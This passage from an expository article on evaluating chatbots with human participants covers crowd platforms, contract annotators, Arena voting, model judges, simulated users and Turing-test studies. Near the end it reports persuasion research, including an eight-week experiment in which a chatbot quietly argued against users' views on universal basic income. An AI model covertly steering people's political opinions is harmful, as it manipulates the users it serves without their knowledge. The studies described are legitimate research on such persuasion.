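Panels also cost more per person. Kay lists minimum rates of $6.50 an hour on Connect and $8.00 on Prolific, while Mechanical Turk required one cent per assignment. For a laboratory that already pays fairly, the platform's fee matters more than these minimums. Douglas and colleagues paid Prolific a 30% fee, compared with 20% on Mechanical Turk. At 30%, the study budgeted earlier would cost about $2,280 instead of $2,104. But if 10% of participants failed the checks instead of 35%, the laboratory would need 240 people instead of 333, and the total would fall to about $1,710.

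### Contracted annotators and experts

Companies such as Scale AI, Mercor, Appen and Outlier recruit people for longer-term work on AI models. TechRepublic describes this newer market as more focused on training, evaluation and specialist feedback. Contracted annotators suit tasks that need long training. In the ABC-Eval study, for instance, only the workers from Surge HQ finished the trial set.

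Contract teams are less suitable for finding out what the public likes, because they usually have few people, each of whom makes many judgements. Suppose ten annotators make 100 comparisons each, and ρ, the similarity between one person's judgements, is 0.1. By the formula for repeated judgements, those 1,000 comparisons contain about as much information as 92 comparisons made by 92 different people. However many comparisons the ten made, they could not provide more information than 100 independent judgements.

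Specialists can also be expensive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to hold conversations, and ordinary Prolific workers £12 an hour. Judging conversations might cost less than holding them, but a laboratory should still have a reason to think that expertise will improve the answers before it hires specialists. A doctor, for example, can notice that a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous, but has no special authority on whether its small talk is pleasant.

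### Volunteers who vote

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own message, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The voters are unpaid, and their millions of votes produce a public ranking.

Arena measures what its visitors prefer when they ask about whatever interests them. Their real requests are an advantage over assigned chats about hobbies. But the voters are self-selected, and researchers know little about who they are. Many judge after only a message or two, so their votes provide little evidence about memory or repetition. Visitors may also favour longer replies, as voters did in *RSI Arena*.

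Companies can also influence the ranking by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that no company was treated unfairly because any of them could submit more versions.

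Equal access doesn't remove the statistical problem. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of five points, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average, by chance. New votes on the chosen version would correct this if the published score excluded the earlier votes. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, but that doesn't affect this statistical argument.

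### Language models as judges and users

A language model can judge thousands of conversations in a few hours at a much lower cost than people, but it is most useful for comparing systems that differ greatly. The judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* usually ranked systems as people did, but that result covers only pairs that people had rated significantly differently. A laboratory cannot assume that the judge will do as well with two similar models.

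Simulated users replace the crowd workers who talked to the system. Researchers prompt a language model to play a customer, such as one who wants to change a flight, and let it talk to the system under test. The two speakers can be different models with different goals, unlike in self-chat. Developers can repeat the same scenario after every change to their system, which would quickly become too expensive with human testers.

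A system may improve only at talking to the simulator, just as practice between two models in GuessWhich brought no detectable benefit with human partners. Simulated users may also be too patient and clear. A real customer might give the wrong date, then leave when the system asks for it a third time.

Companies that sell simulated testing still need people to check it. *Testing the Testers* (2025) examines platforms that test voice systems with simulated callers. People on Prolific compared pairs of simulated calls and, in a separate task, evaluated single calls to provide a standard for the platforms' own judgements. In a pilot, participants needed about twice the length of the audio. At $15 an hour, checking a five-minute call would cost $2.50 per person before fees. A laboratory could have people check a sample of simulated calls and use the simulator for the rest, as long as the two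 kinds of conversation lead to the same conclusions.

### Can people tell a model from a person?

Some studies, such as Turing tests, still require live conversations with people. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited psychology students and people on Prolific. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with another participant and one with a model, and then decided which partner was human. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges identified it as the human 73% of the time.

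The judges chose ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, only 23% of the time. ELIZA served as a kind of control item, showing that many judges could recognize a weak program, so random guessing alone doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.5.

A study in Finland, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), was less decisive. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The study counts this as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. But with so few games, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones could plausibly be anywhere from about −30 to +36 percentage points. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as wrong.

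### Can a model out-persuade an expert?

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how a conversation affected people, rather than what people thought of the model. In their first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. The chat platform then randomly connected each participant, in real time, to a human or AI persuader. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. Participants then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

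The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to champion debaters. The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a tournament for 1,154 Prolific workers and inviting roughly the best tenth. Debaters could choose the policies and were paid to research them. Forty-three returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion change caused by humans, in points | AI's lead, in points |
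|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They imposed both limits together, so it's unclear whether length or speed mattered more, but comparisons between people and models can depend heavily on the rules of the chat page.

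### What happens when people choose the topic?

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned every participant a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly talk about other things. They invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use a chat program built for the study. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it and were paid for weekly tasks such as planning a trip.

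The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a model that openly argued against their view.

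Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which was not statistically different from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects would mean changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The quiet version had few opportunities to persuade anyone. Before the experiment, the researchers had tested it by replaying participants' conversations to see how often it would mention basic income. They expected nearly everyone to encounter the subject at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's page, and the share reached 60% by the end.

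An evaluation with an assigned topic can therefore accurately measure what a model does in that conversation but greatly overstate how much this affects everyday use. The same could apply to other qualities. If a new model is much better at discussing poetry, workers told to discuss poetry will notice the difference, but most users may never bring it up.

The longer study also recorded how opinions of the program changed with use, which researchers cannot measure in a single short chat. Over the first four weeks, participants' average rating of their experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90 out of 5, and their trust in the program rose from 3.27 to 3.42. Their use was still not quite ordinary, because the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.
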